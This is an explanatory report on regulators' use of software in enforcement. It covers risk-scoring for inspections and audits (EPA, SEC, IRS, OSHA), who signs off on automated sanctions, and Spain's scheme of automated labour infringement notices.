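# Algorithmic enforcement by regulators and who signs off on automated sanctions

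## What is algorithmic enforcement, and at what points can software act?

Algorithmic enforcement is the use of software by public agencies to police the laws they administer. Tax authorities, financial regulators, and food and drug inspectorates all use it. Some programs only suggest which company an inspector should visit next. Others calculate a fine and send the notice, and nobody at the agency looks at the case unless the recipient objects. Under public law, an identifiable official has long been expected to take responsibility for a penalty and be able to explain it. How far software upsets that expectation depends mostly on the stage of the case at which it acts and how much the law leaves to judgment.

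The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advises federal agencies on procedure. Its *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) defines regulatory enforcement as detecting, investigating and prosecuting potential violations of the laws an agency administers. Engstrom and Ho's *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (2020) expressly includes audits and routine monitoring in enforcement, even if no formal action follows. A sanction is the burden an agency imposes for a breach, such as a fine, a suspended licence or a stopped payment.

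A targeting tool is software that ranks or flags people or firms for inspection, audit or investigation. A decision tool recommends or makes the finding of a breach or the choice of sanction. If the sanction takes effect without a person deciding the individual case, it is an automated sanction. These labels depend on what the software does, not on its technology. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report to ACUS, likewise traces the problem to automation, because software now supplements and sometimes replaces officials' judgment. ACUS excludes basic computing tools from its definition of an algorithmic tool. That makes sense for a recommendation about AI, but it could miss many automated sanctions, since a program can fine someone for lateness just by comparing two dates.

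### The stages of an enforcement case

An enforcement case begins with data. Much of it arrives unprompted in tax returns, licence renewals and accident reports, and software logs each document with its date of receipt. Agencies also search for data themselves. *AI in Government*, published by the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes how the French tax authority compares aerial images with what taxpayers have declared, and how the Greek tax authority searches satellite images for undeclared swimming pools. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has built an AI agent that goes through online purchases as a shopper would and records the steps, according to the DRCF (2026), a forum of four regulators with digital responsibilities.

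The agency then selects a target. No regulator can inspect everyone, so a targeting tool ranks candidates, often by a score estimating how likely each is to be in breach. Engstrom and Ho describe tools at the US Securities and Exchange Commission that predict insider trading and identify investment advisers who may be violating securities law. A ranking can also reduce the scrutiny a firm receives. The law firm Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026) describes a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pilot that uses AI to identify low-risk facilities for shortened inspections. The FDA presents these one-day visits as a complement to its standard inspections.

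Once investigators have a target, they gather evidence. Software is useful here partly because the records are so long, and ACUS mentions using it to synthesise them and find patterns in complex filings. Software can also generate evidence. Using its shopping agent, the CMA opened investigations into eight businesses and sent advisory letters to a hundred others. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, tried using language models to audit websites for "sludge", design friction that makes it hard, for example, to cancel a subscription. The models simulated customers and completed many audits quickly, but they interpreted web pages imperfectly, and the FCA found human review still essential.

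A finding of breach turns the agency's suspicions into a legal conclusion about a particular person. Software can reach that conclusion unaided when the rule depends on a recorded fact, such as a date or a vehicle's speed. For other rules, agencies may leave the conclusion to a person. The French tax authority, for example, sends anomalies in its aerial images to a human reviewer. The enforcement tasks that ACUS lists as candidates for algorithmic tools (monitoring, detection, choosing subjects and gathering evidence) all come before the finding.

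Some sanctions follow a fixed formula, such as a set amount per day of delay, and software can calculate these on its own. Others require a choice between, for example, a warning, a fine and the loss of a licence. In these cases software can propose an outcome, for instance by matching the case to earlier ones, and a person can then accept or change it.

Notification matters because people can't answer a case without knowing what it is. Software fills in the templates and sends the letters. Brazil's tax administration has also used AI to adjust the tone and message of its letters to the taxpayer's profile. ACUS recommends that an agency disclose in its notice when an algorithmic tool gave it a meaningful basis for the action, so far as existing legal requirements allow.

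Review comes last, inside the agency or before an outside body. In Brazil, software groups similar tax appeals and suggests text to the officers who handle them. Engstrom and Ho describe a tool at the US Social Security Administration that flags errors in judges' draft decisions on disability benefits. Deciding benefit claims is not enforcement, but the same technique would be easy to apply to penalty appeals.

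Software output early in an enforcement process can determine much of what happens later. Agencies find breaches mostly where they look, and they use the targeting tool to decide where to look. By the time an official considers a sanction, the file may contain only documents that a program retrieved and a summary that a program wrote. Naming that official as the decision-maker is accurate for the final step but doesn't account for the earlier ones.

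### What an official can explain

Software for these tasks falls into three broad kinds: fixed rules, statistical models and language models. They differ in how much an official can later explain to the person affected.

Fixed rules are instructions that someone wrote in advance, such as to charge a penalty if a return arrives after the due date. An official can fully explain the result by stating the rule and the recorded facts. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that an administrator can likewise trace the logic of an ordinary database query step by step after an unexpected result. A rule that is easy to explain can still be wrong, and if the programmer misread the statute, the program repeats the mistake in every case it handles. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025), which drafts Australia's federal bills, warns of large numbers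 of inaccurate decisions in a short period.

Developers train a statistical model on past cases instead of writing its rule, and the model finds combinations of features that went along with breaches. A score of 0.93 means, roughly, that this firm resembles firms the agency caught before. The official can say which data went in and how often the model was right in tests, and some methods estimate which features affected the score most, but none of this explains how this firm broke the law. Resemblance may be enough for choosing which firms to visit, since the visit will show whether the suspicion was sound, but it is a poor ground for a penalty. Brookings notes that when an AI system flags someone for investigation, officials may find the reasoning hard to explain or even to reproduce.

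Language models can read a case file and draft the findings. RAPS's *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool Elsa* reported that the FDA gives its staff Elsa, a language-model tool that helps them read, write and summarise. A later version also generates documents. The FDA says staff take part at every stage of work in Elsa. A drafted finding looks like an explanation, but it does not reliably record how the model reached its conclusion. Some of its facts may also be wrong, even if it cites the right section and sets them out in good order.

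Regulators can reduce that risk. One member of the DRCF has its model retrieve passages from an index of approved documents and answer from those. The forum reports that this reduces fabrications but does not eliminate them. Several members also score a model's output against reference answers before using it more widely. These tests measure the model's general performance, but in a particular case an official can honestly offer the draft as reasons only after checking it against the file and agreeing with it.

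### What the law asks of a decision

Administrative law, which controls how public bodies use their powers, developed around human decision-makers. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, describes its traditional purpose as holding human officials to account, supervising their discretion and keeping their decisions within the law.

An enforcement decision first needs legal authority. A 2021 report on machine technology in government, excerpted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2021), lists three requirements: the power to make the decision must exist in law, the person making it must hold that power, and the decision must stay within the power's scope. A statute usually gives the power to an office-holder such as a commissioner. Since no commissioner can decide fifty thousand cases, the law generally allows delegation, a formal transfer of the power to more junior staff.

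Software does not fit easily into this scheme because it holds no office. In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025) advises that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision itself. Parliaments sometimes grant this authority through a deeming provision, a clause that treats the computer's decision as that of a named office-holder. British law is less settled. Mondaq's *AI and public law* reports that the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales and proposes reforms, regards it as an open question whether a public body may lawfully use automation to carry out a particular statutory function. The commission has added a project on the subject to its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025).

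Discretion is a legal power to choose whether or how to act, and its holder must exercise it on the facts of the case. The Australian drafters treat both discretion and evaluative judgement against set criteria as warning signs for automation, because they see more risk in automating decisions that require more human cognition. One of their examples is the decision to start an investigation, yet targeting tools, which act at that point, are popular. The usual answer is that the tool only recommends and an official still decides, but the strength of that answer depends on what the official does with the recommendation.

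Decision-makers have two further duties to the person affected. Where the duty to give reasons applies, they must state the facts they found and the rule they applied, and explain how the rule applies to those facts. The right to be heard requires them to tell the person the case against them and give them a fair chance to answer it, usually before the sanction takes effect. Both duties require someone who can change their mind. For automated sanctions, a decision is attributable when an identifiable office-holder had legal authority to make it, can give the reasons for it and must answer for it.

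### A late return and an unfit licensee

Suppose a statute charges any company 200 euros if its annual return reaches the registry after 31 March. One company's return arrives on 2 April. A program compares the dates, enters the penalty and sends a notice. This is a fixed-formula penalty, which means that a rule leaving no choice sets both the trigger and the amount from recorded facts. In substance, the legislature made the decision when it fixed the date and the sum. The registry's part was to build a program that applies the rule correctly. An official checking the file by hand would reach the same 200 euros, and if the company objects, the argument will be about facts, such as whether the return really arrived on 2 April.

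Suppose another statute lets a regulator suspend a taxi operator's licence if the operator is no longer "a fit and proper person" to hold it. The file contains an eight-year-old fraud conviction and a run of recent complaints, several from the same customer. A statistical model puts the operator in the riskiest one per cent. A language model drafts a finding of unfitness and recommends three months' suspension, and an official reads the draft and clicks "approve".

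The official's signature on this decision does not show who made it. The statute does not settle how much an old conviction counts, whether the complaints show dishonesty or just come from one angry passenger, or why a formal warning would not be enough, so someone has to judge these things. The official made the decision if they worked through these questions and agreed with the draft. But if they approved it because the score was high, the judgement was spread among whoever chose the training cases, whoever set the threshold, and a model that cannot be held accountable.

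"Signing off" can mean two things. Case sign-off is a named official's recorded approval of one sanction against one person or firm. System sign-off is a named official's recorded approval of the rules, thresholds and software that will produce many sanctions. For the late return, signing each notice would add little. It is more useful for someone to check beforehand that the program has the right deadline and can handle a filing website outage on 31 March. For the taxi operator, system sign-off cannot settle whether he is unfit, because the approving official has never seen his case. Case sign-off could, provided that the official has considered the evidence and is free to refuse. Karanicolas doubts that a human in the loop is a sufficient safeguard, since human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful.

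Many real penalties fall between the two. If the filing statute had a single exception, for companies with a reasonable excuse, the formula would still work for most companies, but a person would have to judge claims of illness or flooding.

### How widely agencies use these tools

US law requires federal agencies to list their uses of AI. The published inventory for 2025 has 3,611 uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Karanicolas cites earlier counts of 157 uses in a 2020 study and over 1,200 current and planned uses in a 2023 report by the Government Accountability Office.

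The latest rate of growth is less clear. Government Executive reports 105 per cent over a year, from a base of 1,757. Brookings reports 69 per cent, which fits the 2,133 uses in the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) as of January 2025. The lower figure is probably better, because 1,757 seems to be an incomplete tally. Some of the rise also reflects changes in record-keeping. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found that NASA went from 18 uses to 425 and attributes the jump to a change in reporting. The total includes retired projects and omits the Pentagon. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts only 1,818 of the uses as having reached a pilot or deployment.

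These totals cover everything from chatbots to space science and do not count regulatory enforcement separately. The closest category is law enforcement, which also includes criminal investigation. Brookings counts 170 law enforcement uses in the Justice Department and 86 in Homeland Security.

Agencies marked 445 uses as "high-impact", a label that applies only where the AI output is the principal basis for a decision or action. An agency can fairly easily keep a targeting tool out of this category, because the official who acts on a flag can describe it as one input among several. Brookings matched entries across the two years and found 32 uses that agencies had moved out of the riskier category, including nine for law enforcement at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency explained that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

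Other countries' figures are less complete. In the Australian state of New South Wales, 275 public bodies reported using automated decision-making systems in 2023, according to Government News' *Government watchdog updates ADM guidelines*. The British charity Public Law Project keeps an unofficial register, which by 2025 listed 55 algorithmic tools in administrative decision-making.

Tax offers the best international comparison. The OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025), which covers 58 jurisdictions, reports that 9 per cent of tax administrations used AI in 2016 and 69 per cent did in 2023, when another 24 per cent were introducing it. Uptake is strongest in detecting fraud and evasion, and the OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) also finds notable use in risk assessment, where models help administrations identify taxpayers who may not be complying.

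## How do algorithms choose whom to inspect, and how well do they do it?

Many regulators use tools that give each person or firm a risk score, and inspectors start with the highest scores. In a national test in the United States, such a ranking beat officials' choices by a wide margin, but one in Senegal did clearly worse than officials. How well a ranking works depends largely on which past cases the model learned from and what its designers chose to predict.

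### Building a risk score

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can inspect only a small fraction of hazardous waste sites each year. In 2015 it began working with the University of Chicago on a model to help choose which sites to inspect. *Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Inspection Targeting* (Greenstone, 2018) explains how the team built it.

The team gathered 15 years of records and turned them into tens of thousands of variables, such as a site's location, its industry and its history under various environmental laws. They then trained a model on past inspections to predict whether an inspection would find a severe violation. The model was a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees into one score per site. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the site broke the rules in the last five years or shipped more than five tons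 of waste.

The team trained the model on data from 2000 to 2013, had it predict violations for 2014, and compared the predictions with what inspectors had found that year. In this test on historical data, the model detected 50 per cent more severe violations than the EPA's usual targeting.

The last step is to set the cut-off, the score above which the agency acts. This often depends on the inspection budget. Data Science for Social Good, a fellowship programme whose fellows also built a model for the EPA, looked at the top 5 per cent of its list, or 1,500 inspections out of 30,000, because that was roughly what the agency could carry out. When the budget sets the cut-off, hiring more inspectors can put a site above it even if nothing about the site has changed.

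Envirotec's *Environment Agency to deploy AI to target waste crime and non-compliance* (2026) reports that England's Environment Agency is also moving from routine, time-based inspections to risk-based ones supported by machine learning. The agency plans to search waste returns for anomalies and to use economic data to spot environmental risks from insolvency. An owner's financial trouble may be a good reason to inspect a waste site before the owner abandons it, even though being short of money breaks no environmental rule.

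### What past inspections leave out

An agency usually knows about a breach only if someone looked. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If inspectors have always visited chemical plants and ignored small garages, a model trained on their records has many examples of plants in breach and almost none of garages. Inspectors who follow the model's list then return to the plants, and their findings are used to train it again. Engstrom and Ho point to research on predictive policing, where such a loop can keep sending patrols to the same neighbourhoods even if crime is spread at random.

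According to *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?*, a paper on the EPA project, the model's data covered only about 2 per cent of sites. So testing the model on past inspections could not show how well it would do on the other sites.

Random inspections fix much of this. If a regulator picks firms at random, the breach rate among them is a fair estimate for the whole population, including the kinds of firm nobody suspected. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs a programme in which examiners check a random sample of tax returns almost line by line. The checks are laborious and fall on many people who have done nothing wrong, so they made up only about 2 per cent of audited returns for tax year 2014. Engstrom and Ho propose that agencies go further and have officials decide a random set of cases by hand, as an ongoing check on the software.

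### The SEC's tools

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had no random data of this kind when Engstrom and Ho described its tools in 2020. Two of them look for insider trading, ARTEMIS by repeat offenders and ATLAS by first-time offenders. ARTEMIS typically starts with the announcements that companies must make about important events. One program sorts these by type, such as a merger or a chief executive's dismissal, and another flags those that may deserve investigation. An examiner reviews the results and can request a "bluesheet", a record from brokers of who traded the stock and when.

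ARTEMIS searches these records for unusual patterns among traders. ATLAS is based on the assumption that, over time, people who made money on a trade should have behaved much like people who lost money. Its developers train it on the losers and then apply it to the winners, and it flags as suspicious any winner whose trading looks very different.

The third tool reads the disclosures that investment advisers file and sorts the advisers into high, medium and low risk. It was trained on earlier filings connected with referrals to the SEC's enforcement staff. In effect, it finds advisers who resemble those referred before, so it would have difficulty finding a type of fraud that nobody had noticed. ARTEMIS and ATLAS have a similar weakness because their training data came only from earlier bluesheet requests, not from the whole market.

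SEC enforcement staff were free to ignore the tools, and a bare "high risk" label often failed to persuade them. They wanted to know which section of a disclosure had triggered the label, which pushed the SEC's technologists towards models they could explain. The staff's freedom to ignore the tools was a useful but informal check, which the agency could remove by making the tools mandatory.

In December 2024, Karanicolas still listed detecting suspicious filings and insider trading among the SEC's current uses of machine learning. The data may have improved since 2020, because the SEC had already approved a central record of every order and trade in US stocks and options. That record would fill the gap in trading data, but it would not show which trades were illegal.

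### Ten thousand firms

Suppose a regulator oversees 10,000 firms, and 200 of them are in serious breach. Its tool flags 500 firms, including 100 of the 200 in serious breach. The other 400 flagged firms are not in serious breach.

This tool is very good for choosing which firms to inspect. The regulator would expect to find about 10 serious breaches if it visited 500 firms at random, and with the tool it finds 100. The other 400 firms lose some time to a visit, but the visit itself corrects the mistake of flagging them.

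If the regulator imposed penalties on the same 500 firms, four out of five would not have committed the breach. A one-in-five chance that a firm committed it does not meet any ordinary standard of proof. Another 100 firms that had committed the breach would receive no penalty.

The tool's accuracy rate would not show any of this. The tool classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 firms correctly (100 in breach and 9,400 not), so a supplier could truthfully advertise it as 95 per cent accurate, even though a program that never flagged any firm would be 98 per cent accurate.

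The share of flagged firms that are in breach also depends on how common breaches are. Suppose the regulator uses the same tool in an industry where 2,000 of 10,000 firms are in serious breach. It again catches half of them (1,000) and wrongly flags about 4 per cent of the others (roughly 330). Three in four flagged firms are now in breach. A regulator can therefore infer little about the hit rate in one industry from the hit rate measured in another.

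Raising the cut-off would spare some innocent firms but miss more guilty ones. Even if 95 of every 100 flagged firms were in breach, the agency could not tell which five were compliant until someone investigated.

The case for inspecting on weak suspicion assumes that an inspection is fairly harmless, and some are not. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS conducts about 70 per cent of its audits by post. It typically freezes the refunds of the lowest-income taxpayers during an audit, and if someone does not reply by the deadline, it generally disallows the item they claimed. Being flagged for such an audit is therefore close to a sanction, because a person who does not understand the letter and fails to reply can lose money they were entitled to.

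### Tests in the field

The model's results on historical data did not persuade the EPA's regulators, according to the University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab, so the lab proposed testing the model's choices against the agency's. Bay Area Science's announcement of a talk by the researcher Katherine Meckel describes a multi-year test in which the EPA and the model each chose half of the facilities to inspect. In preliminary results that Greenstone presented, inspectors found severe violations at 22 per cent of the facilities the EPA chose and 40 per cent of those the model chose.

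Later accounts give a similar gain. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* puts the increase in the hit rate at 79 per cent, and the lab puts it at 82 per cent. The paper's estimate from historical data had been 46 per cent. The selective data led to an underestimate of the gain, though they could have led to an overestimate. Even so, on the preliminary figures, inspectors found no severe violation at six in ten of the sites the model picked.

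Greenstone also calculated that using the model nationwide would have uncovered 214 more severe violators in a year of about 1,190 inspections, or as many as were actually found with 535 fewer inspections. This is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the model would keep its 40 per cent hit rate while choosing every site, even though it would have to include sites it ranked lower.

The lab reports that the EPA decided to use the model across its hazardous waste programme. Coverage is still incomplete. E&E News' *Watchdog* reports that, according to the EPA's inspector general, officials inspected 5,499 of 6,827 large generators of hazardous waste between 2020 and 2024. They found violations at 4,661 of the inspected sites, or about 85 per cent. With violations this common, a model that predicted any violation would do little to help inspectors choose among sites, so the Chicago model's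 usefulness depends heavily on how "severe" was defined and by whom.

Senegal's tax authority ran a comparable test with a very different result. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, describes how inspectors chose half of the annual audit programme and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the algorithm had selected, and those audits detected 47 per cent less evasion. Another version of the abstract gives 18 points and 89 per cent, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the inspectors' selections did better in both versions.

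One possible reason is that the inspectors knew things about local firms that were not in the data. They may also have worked harder on cases they picked themselves. *How To Target Enforcement* (2021), an earlier paper on the experiment, describes an attempt to make the inspectors' work easier. For a random subset of desk audits under every selection method, inspectors received detailed third-party data on the taxpayer and a summary of the main risks the score detected.

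Whether inspectors use risk scores is now a separate research question. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* describes a proposed randomised trial that would give EPA inspectors access in stages to risk scores for air pollution. Researchers estimate that the model behind the scores could almost double the detection of violations.

Software can also help by improving the records officials use to choose whom to inspect. *Evidence of How Electronic Reporting and Automated Auditing Affects Regulatory Compliance* (Gray, Shadbegian and Wolverton, 2026) evaluates a programme that had polluters report electronically and checked the reports automatically. Reports became more complete and discharges fell, but reported violations rose, so an agency that counted only violations would have concluded that the programme had made things worse. There were also signs that state authorities were aiming inspections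 more efficiently at plants with recent breaches.

### Choosing what to predict

The best evidence on what an inspection achieves comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). From 1999 to 2014, OSHA kept a target list based on a simple rule. In 2008, for example, a workplace went on the primary list if, per 100 full-time workers, it had reported at least 11 injuries a year that led to absence, restricted work or a transfer, or at least 9 that led to absence. Local offices that could not visit every workplace on their list entered the number they could visit into software, which picked that many at random.

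*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used this lottery to compare similar workplaces that differed only by chance. The sample contained 16,141 listings from 2001 to 2010. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 per cent. Employers reported the injuries themselves, and an inspection might have taught some to report fewer. Johnson and colleagues therefore concentrated on injuries that kept people off work, which are harder to misreport.

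The researchers then simulated other ways of choosing workplaces to inspect. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting those where a model predicted that a visit would reduce injuries most, and nearly as many by inspecting those where a model predicted the most injuries. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, an article for The Regulatory Review, they put the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade. Models trained only on the lists up to 2006 gave similar benefits on later lists, but OSHA did not test these rankings in practice.

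None of these rankings predicts whether an employer has broken the law. A model that ranks workplaces by how much an inspection would improve them may place a dangerous workplace whose managers would ignore the inspector below a safer one whose managers would listen. This makes sense for preventing injuries, but OSHA typically fines employers when its inspectors find violations, so the more cooperative employer would also be more likely to be fined.

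In tax, the outcome an algorithm is designed to predict changes who gets audited. Elzayn and colleagues studied 148 million US returns for tax year 2014. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. From these estimates, they calculated that Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the gap was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low-income workers. The IRS selects these returns largely by software that does not use race as an input.

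The researchers built their own selection models and tested them on randomly audited returns. One model ranked claimants by the total tax they had probably underreported, and another only by how much they had probably overclaimed in credits. For comparison, they also ranked the returns by the true amounts, which no agency could know in advance. They kept the total number of audits the same throughout.

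| How returns are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the predicted outcome reversed the disparity. People often overclaim credits by listing a child who does not qualify. Black claimants made this error more often, perhaps partly because the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child. Non-Black claimants disproportionately had the largest amounts of hidden business income. Prediction errors also seem to have added to the gap; for instance, birth records more often lacked the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

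The IRS keeps its algorithm confidential, so the simulation cannot prove what caused the disparity. But the researchers' credit model, using much the same data, produced audit rates close to the actual ones, and public documents describe the main IRS tool as a search for ineligible credit claims.

Comparing revenue and costs does not settle which outcome is better to target. The model that targeted total tax selected returns with an average of $10,164 underreported, compared with $5,952 for the credit model. However, auditing a return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with about $23 for other audits of credit claimants. Elzayn and colleagues found that the additional tax would substantially exceed the additional cost, though the IRS would probably have to do fewer audits in the short term.

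Researchers disagree about which audits bring in the most money for their cost. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, found that fully maximising the return on audit costs would concentrate audits almost exclusively on lower-income taxpayers. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, estimate that another dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners brings in more than $12, against $5 for people below the median. The two teams used different data and methods. An official who asks only for the best return on audits therefore lets whoever does the calculation decide whether to focus on richer or poorer taxpayers.

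### Who approves these choices

OSHA's old system used a fairly clear rule to choose whom to inspect, which outsiders could see and dispute. The agency set new injury-rate cut-offs each year, and inspectors told employers that they had come because their injury rate was relatively high.

The answer is much less clear at the IRS. The White House budget office had marked the credits as prone to improper payments, but Elzayn and colleagues point out that Congress does not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other underreporting. The agency therefore sets that priority itself. FedScoop's *IRS's AI system to flag returns for audit may include unintended bias* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found no evidence of a comprehensive review of the rules and filters in the Dependent Database, the agency's main tool for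 picking returns. Some of the database's risk scores varied by sex and dated from 2001, according to Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias*, and the IRS was still using them more than twenty years later.

GAO recommended a systematic process for reviewing the selection algorithms, including their data inputs. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) later examined what the IRS had done about the racial disparity, which its commissioner had acknowledged in May 2023. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) found fewer audits of claimants but no defined process for reducing the disparity. TIGTA addressed its recommendation for a monitoring process to the chief of the Taxpayer Services Division.

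Naming an office-holder to make these choices is sensible because they are decisions about enforcement policy. A data scientist can report how many breaches each cut-off would miss and which groups each predicted outcome would expose to audits. Someone with authority over the agency's priorities should then choose between the options as part of system sign-off. In the example of 10,000 firms, the cut-off leaves 100 firms in serious breach that are unlikely to be penalised unless a complaint or a random check exposes them. The official who signs individual penalties cannot correct this because they never receive those firms' files.

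## Which penalties can software issue with little or no human involvement?

Software issues traffic-camera fines and the late-filing penalties of the British and American tax authorities with almost no human involvement, because the record itself shows the breach. In three other schemes, the records are progressively less direct evidence of a breach. Spain has rules for fining employers by matching databases, the Californian city of Fresno fined households based on their water-meter readings, and the US Department of Agriculture bars shops from the food-stamp programme because of patterns in card payments.

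### Spain's automated infringement notices

Spanish law calls an administrative action automated if a public authority performs it entirely by electronic means, with no public employee directly involved (Cerrillo-i-Martínez, *Spain*, 2026). In 2021 the government extended this idea to the labour inspectorate. According to the preamble to *Real Decreto 688/2021, de 3 de agosto* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2021), mass data analysis exposes some breaches, especially in social security, that no official needs to confirm. A typical example is registering a new worker late, since the social security files already record the delay.

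Under the regulation that the decree amended (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 1998), the inspectorate's director must first issue a framework resolution and publish it online. The resolution specifies which breaches the system will handle, which bodies will program, supervise and check it, and which body will answer legal challenges. The director then issues an order for each batch of similar cases, setting the criteria to apply. Together these documents are a form of system sign-off, although the regulation does not require the director to record how often the data match is wrong.

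Software does the next part. It compares the inspectorate's own data with other agencies' databases and generates infringement notices in bulk. Each notice sets out the facts and how the system checked them, and discloses that the action was automated. It carries the inspectorate's electronic seal instead of an inspector's signature. The employer has 15 working days to respond, and what happens next depends on the response:

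- If the employer pays, the fine falls by 40 per cent and the case ends.
- If the employer does nothing, the notice becomes a proposed decision. Software can draft that proposal too, but it goes to the competent authority, such as a provincial social security office, for a final decision.
- If the employer objects, an inspector or sub-inspector must report on the objection when it raises new facts or circumstances, says the notice describes the facts inadequately, or complains of an inability to mount a defence.

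The list of objections is broad, but an employer who accepts every recorded fact and argues only that the law does not cover those facts may not get an inspector's report. The decree's preamble suggests a wider aim, because it says inspection staff will be involved wherever objections need legal assessment.

That is how the scheme is meant to work. In January 2023 it was still in testing and was due to cover only failures to register employees, according to the European Labour Authority's *New regulatory and automated scheme of sanctions to tackle undeclared work* (2023). A year later the inspectorate told visiting officials that software generated the sanctions but inspectors still reviewed them before they went out. The European Labour Authority's *Study visit to Spain* (2024) describes the system as ready for full automation. Díaz Rodríguez reports in *El mundo digital y la Inspección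 de Trabajo* (2026) that it had still not started, and he thinks a launch is unlikely. The inspectorate's plan for 2025 to 2027 does include more algorithmic fraud rules, but the labour ministry (Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social) pairs them with more informational letters based on data matching, a much milder use of the same data.

Díaz Rodríguez points out that Spain's social security treasury already issues debt claims and enforcement orders automatically. A debt claim needs only an unpaid amount, but a sanction also requires fault.

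### Can a database establish fault?

Spanish law allows an administrative sanction only against someone who acted intentionally or negligently. The Constitutional Court held in 1990 that this principle of culpability applies to tax penalties, so the authorities could not punish someone for a result alone. A database date that proves a registration was late does not prove that the employer was careless, since the registration website might have been down or a worker might have given a false identity number.

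Díaz Rodríguez argues that the automated procedure therefore starts by presuming fault. He also thinks the regulation wrongly treats data as facts. Spanish law presumes that what an inspector has personally verified is true. Under the regulation, automated notices will contain "verified facts" even though nobody has visited the firm or questioned anyone. It is unclear whether an employer would have to disprove the data, the conclusion drawn from them, or both.

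The employer can object, and an inspector will then consider the excuse. Díaz Rodríguez concedes that inspectors give fault little thought in very clear cases anyway, but he still distinguishes this from a procedure that assumes fault from the outset. The difference matters most for employers who never object, because nobody may ever ask why they were late.

He offers two solutions. One is a more advanced system that weighs individual circumstances, but German law would forbid that because it allows full automation only where the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. The other is to weaken the culpability requirement for a few very objective breaches. The legislature could declare, for example, that no office mishap excuses letting someone start work unregistered, now that employers can register staff online. Conventional software could then apply the rule. Employers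 would lose a defence, but through an open vote rather than the design of a database query.

Spanish scholars disagree more generally about automating discretionary decisions. Ponce would reserve such decisions for humans, while Huergo Lora sees nothing invalid in using algorithmic predictions among other factors. Cerrillo-i-Martínez, who cites both, rejects a single answer for all cases. The inspectorate has not yet sent fully automated notices, so Spanish courts have had none to review.

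In *Sentencia 84/2022, de 27 de junio de 2022* (2022), the Tribunal Constitucional ruled on a case in which a transport authority sent notices to a man's official electronic address and sanctioned him without his knowing about them. The court found that this breached his rights to defend himself and to be informed of the accusation. The labour scheme also relies on electronic notices and treats silence as a reason to proceed, so it could easily cause the same injustice in many cases.

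Automation may also add to the workload of the inspectors it is meant to relieve. The Inspección de Trabajo y Seguridad Social detected 130,416 infringements in 2024 and proposed about €541 million in sanctions. According to García Rubio (2026), in *Reflexiones y propuestas de revisión sobre la Inspección de Trabajo*, it had 1,077 inspectors and 1,362 sub-inspectors at the end of that year. She expects mass data processing to lead to more sanction proceedings, and so to more objections that inspectors must report on. The law firm Cuatrecasas warned in *Sanctioned by a robot* (2021) that an employer who repeatedly files late could face a separate infringement for each delay. Inspectors had previously left many such breaches unpunished because there were too many to investigate one by one.

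### The price of objecting

To get the 40 per cent reduction, the employer must pay before the final decision and waive any administrative challenge, and the payment counts as an admission of responsibility. The notice comes with a payment slip that already includes the discount, which the system applies.

Suppose the proposed fine is €1,000. The employer can pay €600 now, or object and pay either nothing or the full €1,000. If objecting is free, it makes financial sense only when the chance of success is above 40 per cent. If the objection costs €200 in advice and staff time, the chance has to exceed 60 per cent. An employer with a 55 per cent chance of winning would then do better to pay, and a cautious employer would want a chance well above 60 per cent before objecting.

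Liable parties can also face pressure from each other. When several are liable for the same breach, they get the reduction only if at least one offers to pay and none of the others objects. A subcontractor with a good defence could therefore deprive its business partner of the reduction by objecting.

The government defends the discount as a saving for both sides because it removes procedural steps and speeds up collection. In a paper on the draft decree, the Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social also linked the rules on reductions to better revenue collection. An employer who is plainly in breach does benefit from these savings. Spain's general law on administrative procedure already provided for such discounts before the automated scheme existed.

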